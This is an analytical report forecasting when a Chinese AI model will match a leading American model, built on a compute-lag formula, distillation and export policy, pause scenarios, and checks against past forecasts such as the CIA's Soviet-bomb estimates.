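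Policy can also loosen, and that depends partly on Beijing. Mint reports that a large number of Nvidia H200s, which Beijing has kept out of the mainland, are said to be in Hong Kong. The Chinese government could let them in whenever the chip shortage became severe enough.

### Losing Taiwan's chips

American chip designers depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and so do the Chinese companies that buy, rent or smuggle their chips. A blockade, a war or a severe earthquake would therefore cut off new supplies to both the leader and the follower. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so both sides would keep their existing capability but add to it more slowly.

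*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* shows how large such a delay could be. In it, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods, and that laboratories find better methods only by spending compute on experiments. Since compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

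growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

As a partial check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between compute and horizon was close to the straight line the theory predicts, although it flattened somewhat for the largest models. They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI agents reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

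These dates are based on a seven-month doubling time, and the horizon has grown faster since, so the four-year difference between them is more useful than either date. The slowdown in the calculation is also gradual and financial, whereas a shock in Taiwan would be abrupt and could come sooner. But the model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more chips. If they can, the delay would be shorter.

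The lag formula gives a rougher estimate for catching up. Suppose the follower is six months behind when chip deliveries stop, and neither side's compute grows afterwards. The follower then has to reach the leader's level on that day through better methods alone. Instead of six months, this takes 14.8 months if methods improve threefold a year, or 11.4 months if they improve sixfold. If the lack of new chips for experiments halved the pace of improvement, these times would double to 30 and 23 months. A forecast for reaching a fixed level would therefore move back by at least five months, and perhaps by two years.

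But a war could narrow the American lead at the moving frontier. The United States would lose most of its supply of new chips, while China would lose foreign chips but keep those SMIC makes for Huawei. If Chinese compute grew by half each year and American compute stood still, R would fall from 16 to 10.7 after one year and 7.1 after two. That growth depends on SMIC's foreign machines, which would be hard to maintain in a war.

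Timing limits how much weight a near-term forecast should give to Taiwan. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that new chip factories will matter over the next decade but not before 2028, so a fast AI takeoff would run on existing capacity. Losing current factories would matter sooner than building new ones, because next year's deliveries would stop. Even so, a Chinese model due in spring 2027 will train on chips that are already running.

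Peace is a separate assumption because a crisis could break relations between the United States and China without affecting Taiwan's factories. American companies might then have to block all Chinese users, and foreign data centres might have to drop all Chinese tenants. In the formula, m would fall towards 1 as R rose. Researchers would also stop travelling, which would raise d.

### What happens if the leader slows down

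David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, gave the usual reason for assuming that AI development will proceed at full speed. 80,000 Hours reports him saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Dario Amodei argues that this lead also limits how long development can be slowed, since a six-month lead allows six months of delay. He therefore urges democracies to keep the lead as large as possible, in a sentence from his essay that Qian quotes.

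The argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace whatever the Americans did. A ChinaTalk article disputes this, comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. It argues that they would benefit less from following American developers if the Americans slowed down. The article considers two kinds of slowdown.

A government could cap the compute that laboratories use for development, or restrict the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one. The lag formula supports that for moderate cuts. If American laboratories halved their compute, R would fall from 16 to 8 and the lead would shrink by 3.1 months. A three-quarters cut would eliminate the whole present lead of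 6.1 months, unless copying became less helpful as the gap closed.

Laboratories could keep developing at full speed but hold finished models back for testing. Suppose distillation and similar help put Chinese laboratories six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American laboratories hold each model back six months longer. ChinaTalk reasons that Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the best released American and Chinese models might hardly change.

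If American developers waited six more months to release their models, China would probably lose at most six months. If the true lag is eight months and American models already wait two months for release, the newest released model would then be about eight months behind the frontier. Chinese developers have already reached that level, so they would have nothing better to copy. But as they fell further behind, the released models would become useful again, and the loss would settle at less than six months. If it settled at three, the true lag would grow by three months while the lag behind released models shrank by three, so someone who tracked only released models would conclude that China was catching up.

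Many safety laws fit neither category. Astral Codex Ten points out that current proposals mostly ask companies to publish a safety policy, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find, which costs very little compared with a training run. A forecaster who treats every such law as a slowdown will predict too early a date for China to catch up.

### Gan's model of a halted leader

The economist Li Gan has put the fading value of copying into equations. In the model that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out, the follower advances by its own research and by diffusion from the leader:

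follower's speed = a + δ × G.

Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, a rises as the follower gains compute and as its AI systems get better at research. With a constant a, the result takes only a few steps:

1. The leader halts with a gap of G₀. The gap now shrinks by a + δG a month, quickly at first and then more slowly, because there is less and less to copy.
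2. It reaches zero after ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.
3. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months, which is shorter than the catch-up time.

If u is 3.9 and δ is 13.2 percent a month, for example, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12. The leader could therefore stop for 12 months before the follower drew level, twice the six months that Amodei's rule allows.

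However, the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with the six-month lag, and Gan chose a and δ to fit both. In the resulting model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a share nobody has measured. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so its timings do not apply directly to a forecast about 2027.

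The result changes a good deal when the follower can do more for itself. In each of these cases it starts six months behind.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Compute this takes, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
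| 0.71 | 50% | none | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 100% | none | 4.4 months |

With equal compute, the catch-up time is shorter than the lag because the follower has more compute today than the leader had when it made the same progress. Gan's main case, at the other extreme, gives the follower the research speed of a laboratory with about one fifty-eighth of the leader's compute. The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 means the follower has about 6 percent of the leader's compute, which is close to the second row, so nine months is a better reading of the model for China than 12.

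The lag formula also gives a similar range. If copying is worth nothing once the follower has caught up, m is 1 at that point, and the follower must have multiplied its own effective compute by R. At an R of 16, this takes 12.3 months if methods improve threefold a year and 9.8 months if they improve sixfold. It would take longer if Chinese methods improved more slowly without American ones to adopt. A halt of eight or nine months therefore seems possible with a six-month lead, but it would use up the whole lead.

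In the model, a leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's main case, that takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The figure is this low because Gan assumes the follower's research is very slow. In the second row of the table, the minimum would be nearly 4 percent.

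Gan mainly studies a pause that both countries agree to. Both stop developing stronger models, so the gap stays fixed, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. One that broke it after a year would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The other side has less and less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months in the worked example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. That figure depends on values for survival and strategic control that Gan chose for illustration, and halving the cost of monitoring raises it to 31.8 months. The catch-up time shrinks regardless of those values, as long as compute keeps growing. A forecast conditional on a mutual pause should therefore say when the pause ends, and assume that a follower would catch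 up faster afterwards than it would have at the start.

Tighter controls would also give the leader more time to pause. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A mutual pause is unlikely in the near future, but the US and Chinese governments are talking. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would include a channel for warnings about serious incidents and an exchange of practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet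 Sputnik.

Neither measure limits development. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that the relationship allows. He thinks China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Paul Triolo told VOA that the incident channel would first require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents.

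The record of US-China talks on AI is another reason for forecasters not to treat the political mood at any one time as permanent. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, American officials raised the dangers of runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls, according to Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later that year the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI. Four months later the two governments had agreed to the dialogue.

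The rental rule took effect about a week after Bessent spoke, so dialogue and tighter controls can evidently go together. A forecast that assigns one probability to "better relations" and another to "worse relations" has no clear category for November 2026.

### Taking a preferred policy as the baseline

People who want a policy tend to forecast as if it were already in place. A supporter of export controls may cite an American lead of 12 to 24 months, although that figure applies only if governments close the loopholes. An advocate of pacing may assume that Chinese laboratories will slow down when American ones do, and an opponent may assume that they won't. Each of these writers treats one possible outcome as certain without saying so.

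Assuming that current law will last is also risky. In less than two years, the US government shelved one export rule, suspended another, loosened a third and then restricted renting. Forecasters should therefore allow a fair chance that the rules will tighten or loosen again within any twelve months.

Forecasters can check this assumption by writing down the probability of a policy before working out how it would change the date. They can also ask someone who opposes the policy for the same number. If the two estimates are 80 and 30 percent, the disagreement about the date may be mostly about politics, and more evidence on chips or distillation won't settle it.

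### Conditional dates for Astra

The table applies this to when a Chinese model will match GPT-6 Astra, as of early December 2026. It starts from an R of 16, an m of 4 and methods that improve threefold a year. The probabilities are illustrative judgements, and the dates are based on the assumption that lost compute affects new models immediately.

| Condition, by the end of January 2027 | Probability | A Chinese model matches Astra in |
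|---|---|---|
| Washington suspends the rental rule or licenses most existing contracts | 20% | March 2027 |
| The rule stays, and China loses the rented quarter of its compute | 55% | April 2027 |
| The same, and help from distillation falls by half | 23% | July 2027 |
| A break in relations ends both renting and distillation | 2% | October 2027 |

The last date would be later still if Taiwan's chips stopped as well. Answers already collected from American models could bring it forward.

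Pacing has no row because Astra is a fixed target that OpenAI has already released. In a forecast about whichever American model is best at the time, pacing might be the most important branch.

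## Turning the assumptions into a range of dates

The Astra question is when a Chinese developer will publicly release a model that scores at least 167 on the ECI. Putting the estimates of chips, distillation, secrecy and policy into the lag formula gives an answer. Unless stated otherwise, the leader's compute is assumed to grow fivefold a year and methods to improve threefold a year. The dates and probabilities below are this report's own calculations, except where a source is named.

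### Three cases with a constant lag

R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and m is the factor by which other developers' models multiply the follower's effective compute. All three cases start from Astra's release on 3 September 2026.

| Case | R | m | Lag | A Chinese model matches Astra in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from other developers' models | 16 | 1 | 12.3 months | September 2027 |
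| Help from distillation | 16 | 4 | 6.1 months | March 2027 |
| Help from distillation, methods six months late | 16 | 4 | 8.6 months | May 2027 |

The March date agrees with the 6.0-month lag the ECI showed on the day of Astra's release. This is weak support for the formula, because an m of 4 is almost exactly the value that reproduces the measured lag. The May date requires a lag 2.6 months longer than the measured one, so it describes a future in which American laboratories hide their methods better but their models remain just as easy to copy.

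Compute estimates for one pair of models match an R of 16, but the match may be luck, because other pairs give very different ratios. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 4.2 × 10²⁴, a ratio of about 16, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. GPT-5 used only 4.4 times as much compute as the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which would imply an unaided lag of 6.6 months. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps 119 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, which would imply a lag of 21 months, yet it scored just 2.4 ECI points higher.

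### Why a constant lag is an assumption

The lag stays constant only if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, new methods keep reaching it equally quickly, and m doesn't change. If the follower's compute grows more slowly, the time it needs to reach a fixed level is

catch-up time = ln(R/m) / (follower's own growth rate).

Suppose Chinese compute only doubles each year. With methods improving threefold, Chinese effective compute grows sixfold a year, a rate of ln 6 ≈ 1.79. The catch-up time is then 9.3 months (June 2027) for an m of 4 and 18.6 months (March 2028) for an m of 1. The lag on the starting day is still 6.1 or 12.3 months, respectively, because it depends on how fast the leader grew in the past. A year later, R would have risen from 16 to 40, and the lag for an m of 4 would have grown from 6.1 to 10.2 months.

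ECI scores allow a check that doesn't require estimating compute. Kimi K3 scored 9.7 points lower than Astra. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to measure how fast each country's record score rose until Kimi K3 was announced on 16 July 2026, then projects China's record forward from that day at the same pace.

| Start of the period | Chinese record, points a year | American record, points a year | China reaches 167 in |
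|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 11.9 | 13.3 | May 2027 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 12.9 | 15.4 | April 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 17.5 | 15.1 | February 2027 |

China was gaining on the United States only when measured from December 2025, and that result depends on one model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. If the period had ended on 15 July, the day before Kimi K3 was announced, the Chinese pace since December would have been 11.4 points a year instead of 17.5. A forecaster who picks the shortest period gets the earliest date, mostly because of that model.

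The choice of index also affects whether the lag appears constant. In July scaling01 extrapolated the American and Chinese trends on two indices. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. The analysis also found that Moonshot was improving by 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai by 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18.1 without it, so one model with an estimated score raised the slope by more than a third.

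### Changing one assumption at a time

The sensitivity table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The baseline is R = 16 and m = 4, which gives 6.1 months and March 2027.

| Single change | Time to match Astra | Date |
|---|---|---|
| R is 10 | 4.1 months | January 2027 |
| Methods improve sixfold a year | 4.9 months | January 2027 |
| China loses a quarter of its compute | 7.4 months | April 2027 |
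| Methods arrive six months late | 8.6 months | May 2027 |
| Help from distillation halves | 9.2 months | June 2027 |
| Chinese compute grows twofold a year | 9.3 months | June 2027 |

The table shows which inputs matter, but it misleads in several ways. The two January dates come from different estimates of present conditions, while the other dates come from changes in those conditions. If R is 10, distillation must be helping less than an m of 4 implies, because the measured lag is still six months. An m of about 2.6 restores that lag and returns the forecast to early March. The forecast also returns to early March if methods improve sixfold and m is about 2.9. Better information about R would therefore hardly change a forecast in which present conditions continue. It would mainly change the estimate of how far behind China would fall if help from other models ended, since the unaided lag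 is 10.2 months at an R of 10 and 12.3 months at an R of 16.

Policy changes also tend to come together. Three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September 2026, and the rule on rented chips followed ten weeks later. Suppose tighter chip rules and tighter limits on model access each have a 30 percent chance. If they were independent, both would happen 9 percent of the time. If tighter chip rules raise the chance of tighter limits on model access to 70 percent, both happen 21 percent of the time. The sensitivity table has no row for both changes happening together.

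Whether secrecy reduces distillation depends on what a laboratory hides. Hiding a model's reasoning lowers m, and it may also lengthen the delay in methods, because the reasoning can reveal how the laboratory trained the model. If a laboratory stops publishing research but still sells access to its model, the delay in methods lengthens, while m holds steady or rises because followers have more reason to study the model's answers.

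Several changes together can also cause a longer delay than the sum of their separate delays. If China loses a quarter of its compute, distillation helps half as much, and Chinese compute then grows only twofold a year, matching Astra takes 15.9 months, until late December 2027. Adding the three separate delays to the starting figure gives only 13.6 months. The difference is 2.3 months because, when compute grows more slowly, making up for the other two losses takes longer.

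### Counting the same help twice

Double counting is the error most likely to produce a badly wrong date. Epoch AI's average Chinese lag of seven months already reflects developers' access to rented and smuggled chips, published research and the answers of American models. A forecaster who subtracts another 6.1 months for distillation gets a lag of less than a month and predicts that a Chinese model will match Astra by the end of September 2026. The 6.1-month reduction applies instead to the unaided lag of 12.3 months.

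A forecaster can avoid the error in two ways. One is to start from the lag expected without outside help and subtract the effect of each kind of help once. The other is to start from the measured lag and adjust it only for expected changes in that help. If Chinese laboratories will distil American models about as much next year as they did last year, the second method requires no adjustment for distillation, however much it helps them.

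A forecaster can also count losses twice. An R of 16 includes rented chips, so losing them raises R. An R of 43 already excludes them because it is based only on chips made in Chinese factories, so a forecaster who starts from 43 and adds a delay for the rental rule removes the rented chips twice.

Forecasters can make the same mistake when a new report describes an old practice. The Information names DeepSeek and Moonshot in its article on Chinese laboratories trying to extract Astra's capabilities. This justifies an earlier date only if the laboratories are learning more from Astra than they learned from earlier American models.

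### From four branches to one distribution

The conditional forecast for Astra has four political branches, each with an illustrative probability. The central estimate is 6.1 months after Astra's release if Washington relaxes the rental rule by the end of January 2027 (20 percent), 7.4 months if the rule stays (55 percent), 10.5 months if help from distillation also halves (23 percent), and 13.6 months if relations break down (2 percent).

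Treating these four times as the only possible ones would put a 98 percent chance on a match by the end of July 2027. That is far too confident, because all four come from one formula with uncertain inputs, and developers release models in steps. This calculation therefore assumes an 80 percent chance, within each branch, that the actual time is between two-thirds of the central time and one and a half times it. In the first branch, that range is 4.1 to 9.2 months. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale fits these ranges and has a longer tail towards late dates. Adding the four curves, each weighted by its branch's probability, gives one distribution.

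| A Chinese model has matched Astra by | Probability |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 3% |
| 31 March 2027 | 38% |
| 30 June 2027 | 74% |
| 30 September 2027 | 91% |
| 31 December 2027 | 97% |

The median date for a match is late April 2027, with a 10 percent chance of a match by late January and a 10 percent chance that it takes until after late September. The chance of a match by the end of July falls from 98 to 81 percent.

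The late tail is the least reliable part of the distribution, because every branch assumes that Chinese compute grows fivefold a year after any initial loss. If it grew only twofold wherever the rental rule stayed in force, the median would move to early August 2027 and the 90th percentile to April 2028. Twofold growth is a pessimistic assumption for China, given Epoch AI's guess that the compute ratio has not changed much. But even a one-in-four chance of it puts the median in mid-May and the 90th percentile in late November, and this wider range is more prudent for planning.

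Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for instead of relying on a single date, and to decide in advance what would make them reassess. A software maker might prepare for a match in January, even though that is unlikely, because being late would harm it more than being early. Planners can also use the branches to revise the forecast. If January ends with the rental rule fully in force and no match, the first branch drops out, along with the earliest dates in the others. The median then moves about three weeks later, to 19 May.

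### Evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026, 50 days after OpenAI released Astra. The model scored 55 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken Astra on that index.

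Four days after the announcement, Artificial Analysis replaced its index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version and Astra scored 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed. This counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60 percent of the index. Artificial Analysis also removed three older tests and added new ones in coding and scientific research. The wider gap is consistent with Kimi K3.1 Pro having been tuned to public tests, but the new tasks may instead expose real weaknesses in the model.

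EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days. That figure comes from an index that tracks progress over time. On a separate index, the Intelligence Index, the same article puts the model 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, so the headline figure of 93 days does not measure the time needed to catch Astra.

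The Astra question depends on the ECI, and a score on another index is a poor substitute. Before Epoch AI rated Kimi K3, scaling01 used the model's Artificial Analysis score to estimate an ECI of 158.3, with an 80 percent interval from 154.5 to 162.0. Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 was close to the estimate, but the interval spans 7.5 points, which is more than six months of progress at the frontier's current pace. To reach 167, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had to gain 9.7 points over Kimi K3 in 99 days, a rate of 36 points a year. Such a jump looks unlikely given the new index, so the small chance of a match by the end of 2026 is reasonable.

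OpenAI's later releases could still help Chinese developers reach this fixed target. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at a price per token 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Distillation helps less as the student model's capability approaches the teacher's, but a Chinese laboratory aiming at GPT-6 Astra's level can now try to learn from a better and cheaper model. This supports holding m constant up to that level, provided that OpenAI's defences don't block the attempt.

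A Chinese model that matched Astra would still trail the American frontier. On Epoch AI's trend, that frontier reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 166 to 176. If the trend continued until late April, the frontier would be at about 174, seven points above a Chinese model that had just matched Astra.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lag that stays constant in months becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. Before reasoning models, capability rose by six ECI points a year, so a seven-month lag equalled 3.5 points. At the current pace of 14 points a year, the same lag equals about eight points, and it would equal about 16 if AI systems doubled the pace of research.

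The follower's lag in months can shrink even as the leader's advantage in effective compute grows. Suppose R is 16, m is 4, and new methods take four months to reach the follower. If methods improve threefold a year, the follower is 7.8 months behind and the leader has 5.8 times its effective compute. If AI systems raise the improvement to ninefold a year on both sides, the lag falls to 6.7 months, but the leader has 8.3 times the follower's effective compute, because four months of unpublished methods add more to its advantage when methods improve faster.

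The follower does worse if only the leader's research speeds up. If both sides added chips at the same rate, but the leader's methods improved ninefold a year and the follower's only threefold, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's would triple every year. The lag would grow by about three and a half months a year.

Nobody knows how evenly the benefit will spread. Laboratories use their own unreleased models for research, which favours the leader. But followers also have capable assistants and can use the leader's public models. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run an experiment. This skill is especially valuable to a laboratory short of chips.

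Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains is how much AI accelerates AI research. They suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, forecasters should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. Laboratories can measure this much better than outsiders, but competition gives them reasons not to share the figures.

Faster research in China would bring forward the forecast date for Astra, but faster research at OpenAI wouldn't delay it, because the target is fixed. If Chinese methods began improving sixfold a year on the day of Astra's release, the time needed with an m of 4 would fall from 6.1 months to 4.9. Faster research at the leader would matter much more if the forecast were about the best American model at the time.

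### What expert surveys can check

Survey answers don't depend on the lag formula, but few surveys ask about dates for a particular country. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran the survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses.

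Respondents moved a slider on a 100-point scale that ran from two or three capable actors to dozens with independent capacity. They were told to treat the frontier as a moving target. Forty-six percent expected the capability to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread. Answers clustered towards both ends of the scale, and only 10 percent fell between 40 and 60.

The council recruited respondents by email from its own members and partner institutes. Of those who gave their background, 84 percent were based in North America and 17 percent worked mainly in AI or computer science research. Seventy-three percent rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, compared with 39 percent for technical developments in AI. The results are therefore better evidence of what foreign-policy specialists expect than of what laboratories can build.

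Age accounts for part of the split. Sixty-one percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, as did 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those 65 or older. The published description of the scale puts concentration at zero in one place and above 50 in another. But weighting the three age groups by size gives 46 percent for concentration, the same as the overall result, so the age figures are probably not reversed.

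Brandt and Segal also asked which events would change the outcome. More than 60 percent of respondents thought that nationalising a frontier laboratory would concentrate the capability, and more than 65 percent thought that a major open-source release would spread it. Fifty-three percent said that a conflict between the United States and China would increase concentration. That last result is consistent with the late date in the fourth political branch, where a break in relations cuts off outside help, but it doesn't indicate how many months China would lose.

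The survey cannot confirm or refute a median of late April 2027. Respondents might disagree about whether a Chinese laboratory that stays six months behind until 2035 counts as capable of building frontier AI. Brandt and Segal suggest that different understandings of diffusion may explain the two clusters, along with disagreement over whether more compute will keep producing better models.

Surveys with explicit dates are also too imprecise to check a forecast measured in months. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about advanced AI can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Averaging the council's answers would create another problem, because the result would probably fall near the middle of the scale, where hardly any respondents placed themselves.

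## Checking the assumptions against past forecasts

Forecasts whose dates have passed can show which assumptions tend to fail, while surveys can't be used to check a forecast measured in months. Few AI forecasts have passed their dates. The record is longer for nuclear weapons, because American officials spent years predicting who would get the bomb and when.

### How to check a forecast

Intelligence analysts have a technique for this, the key assumptions check. They write down everything that must be true for a judgement to hold, then question each item. It is one of the methods in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for analysts who work with incomplete and ambiguous information. Adapted to a catch-up date, the check has four steps:

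1. List the assumptions, including those the forecaster never stated.
2. Work out how far the date would move if each one failed, and set aside those that would hardly move it.
3. For each of the others, name something observable that would show it failing, and a date by which to look.
4. Fix the scoring rule before the result is known.

The table applies the first three steps to the GPT-6 Astra forecast, starting from the central case of March 2027.

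| Assumption, and how it might fail | New date | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps its rented chips (it loses a quarter of its compute) | April 2027 | Moonshot releases no new flagship by the end of March |
| American methods reach China quickly (they take six months) | May 2027 | No Chinese laboratory reproduces a new American method within six months |
| American models stay as useful to copy (the help halves) | June 2027 | New Chinese models fall behind in programming as well as mathematics |
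| Chinese compute grows fivefold a year (it only doubles) | June 2027 | Chinese companies' chip purchases grow far more slowly than American ones |
| Taiwan's factories keep making chips | Little change | None needed |
| OpenAI keeps developing at full speed | No change | None needed |

The last two assumptions do not affect this forecast because the chips for a spring 2027 model are already running and Astra is a fixed target. Both assumptions would matter in a forecast about the best American model of 2030.

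A common choice for the fourth step is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Astra forecast gives a 38 percent chance of a match by the end of March 2027, 74 percent by the end of June and 91 percent by the end of September. If the match comes in May, these probabilities score 0.14, 0.07 and 0.01, an average of 0.07. If it comes in November, the average is 0.51, about twice the score for saying 50 percent each time.

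The rule must also specify which edition of the ECI counts. The Astra question uses a score of 167, but Astra's score could change to 165 or 169 when Epoch AI refits the index. A fair rule would compare both models' scores in the first edition that includes the Chinese model.

### Heim's forecast for 2025

In April 2025 Lennart Heim wrote in ChinaTalk that China would "likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year". He pointed to the dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC, stockpiled memory and slow enforcement of American rules. He didn't say which American model or test he meant. In the edition of Epoch AI's index with data to December 2025, the best Chinese model of the year was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with a score of 145.3.

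| American model to match | Score | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.0 | Matched in July |
| o3, April 2025 | 146.8 | Missed by 1.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, best at the end of the year | 154.0 | Missed by 8.7 points |

Heim's sentence most plainly means that Chinese models would equal the best American ones by December, and on that reading the forecast clearly failed. However, Epoch AI's later rescoring of DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the middle result from a narrow miss to a match, and a supporter of the forecast could also cite the 2.7 percent gap on Arena.

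The assumption about chips was probably not what made Heim's forecast wrong. Chinese developers had enough chips to raise their best score by six points between April and December. The American frontier rose by seven points over the same period, so the gap grew from 7.4 points to 8.7. To close it, Chinese developers would have had to improve by about 21 points a year, roughly twice the frontier's pace over those months. In the article, Heim explains what China could build with its chips but says little about what American laboratories would build in the meantime.

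The failure does not affect Heim's main argument. He thought total compute mattered more than model comparisons because it determines how many AI "employees" an economy can run, and the United States had about ten times as much compute.

Heim didn't give a percentage either. His Brier score is 0.36 if "likely" meant 60 percent and 0.64 if it meant 80 percent. Ben Cottier's 2022 predictions about openness are easier to judge because he gave a percentage for each.

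### The three-to-six-month lag

The AI Futures Project's scenario, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028, has two years left, so any score is provisional and depends on the measure used. On the ECI, the lag was between three and six months on about two-thirds of the days from 19 May to 3 September 2026. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is outside the range. If the forecast covers unreleased models, as a scenario about a national AI project arguably should, an additional two-month American lead in those models would put the lag above six months throughout that summer.

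The project's assumptions have been less accurate than the number it forecast. It assumed that China would begin merging its companies' compute in 2026, and said that America's compute lead would be wider otherwise. There is little sign of a merger. With compute still divided among companies, the lag formula puts DeepSeek about 12 months behind Google if DeepSeek gets no help from other developers' models. The measured lag was much shorter, so something else must have made up the difference, such as distillation or faster progress in methods.

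The project did expect China to steal algorithmic secrets and finished model weights. Distillation resembles this theft but requires only a customer's access to a model, so it is easier to start than a theft of weights and easier for an American laboratory to disrupt. Anyone who checked only the forecast lag against the actual one would miss this weakness and might trust the same range in 2027, when distillation could help China less.

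Elon Musk and Tang Jie made shorter-term forecasts of when a Chinese model would rival Claude Fable 5. Musk expected one in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang expected one earlier. By Arena's web-coding ranking, Tang's forecast came true within weeks, when Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was five points behind. Chinese models have gained 12.9 points a year since July 2025, and at that pace five points would take 4.7 months, which would put a match in early December 2026. That date would also make Tang right, but it is only a few weeks before the quarter Musk named, so a small error in either model's score could change which forecast is correct.

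### How the CIA misjudged the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. The CIA had been forecasting the date since 1946. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the agency's historian Steury (2005) traces how the estimates changed.

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible | Most probable |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
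| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise and less accurate. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The *Estimate* put the most probable date five years away, but the Soviets needed only another 14 months.

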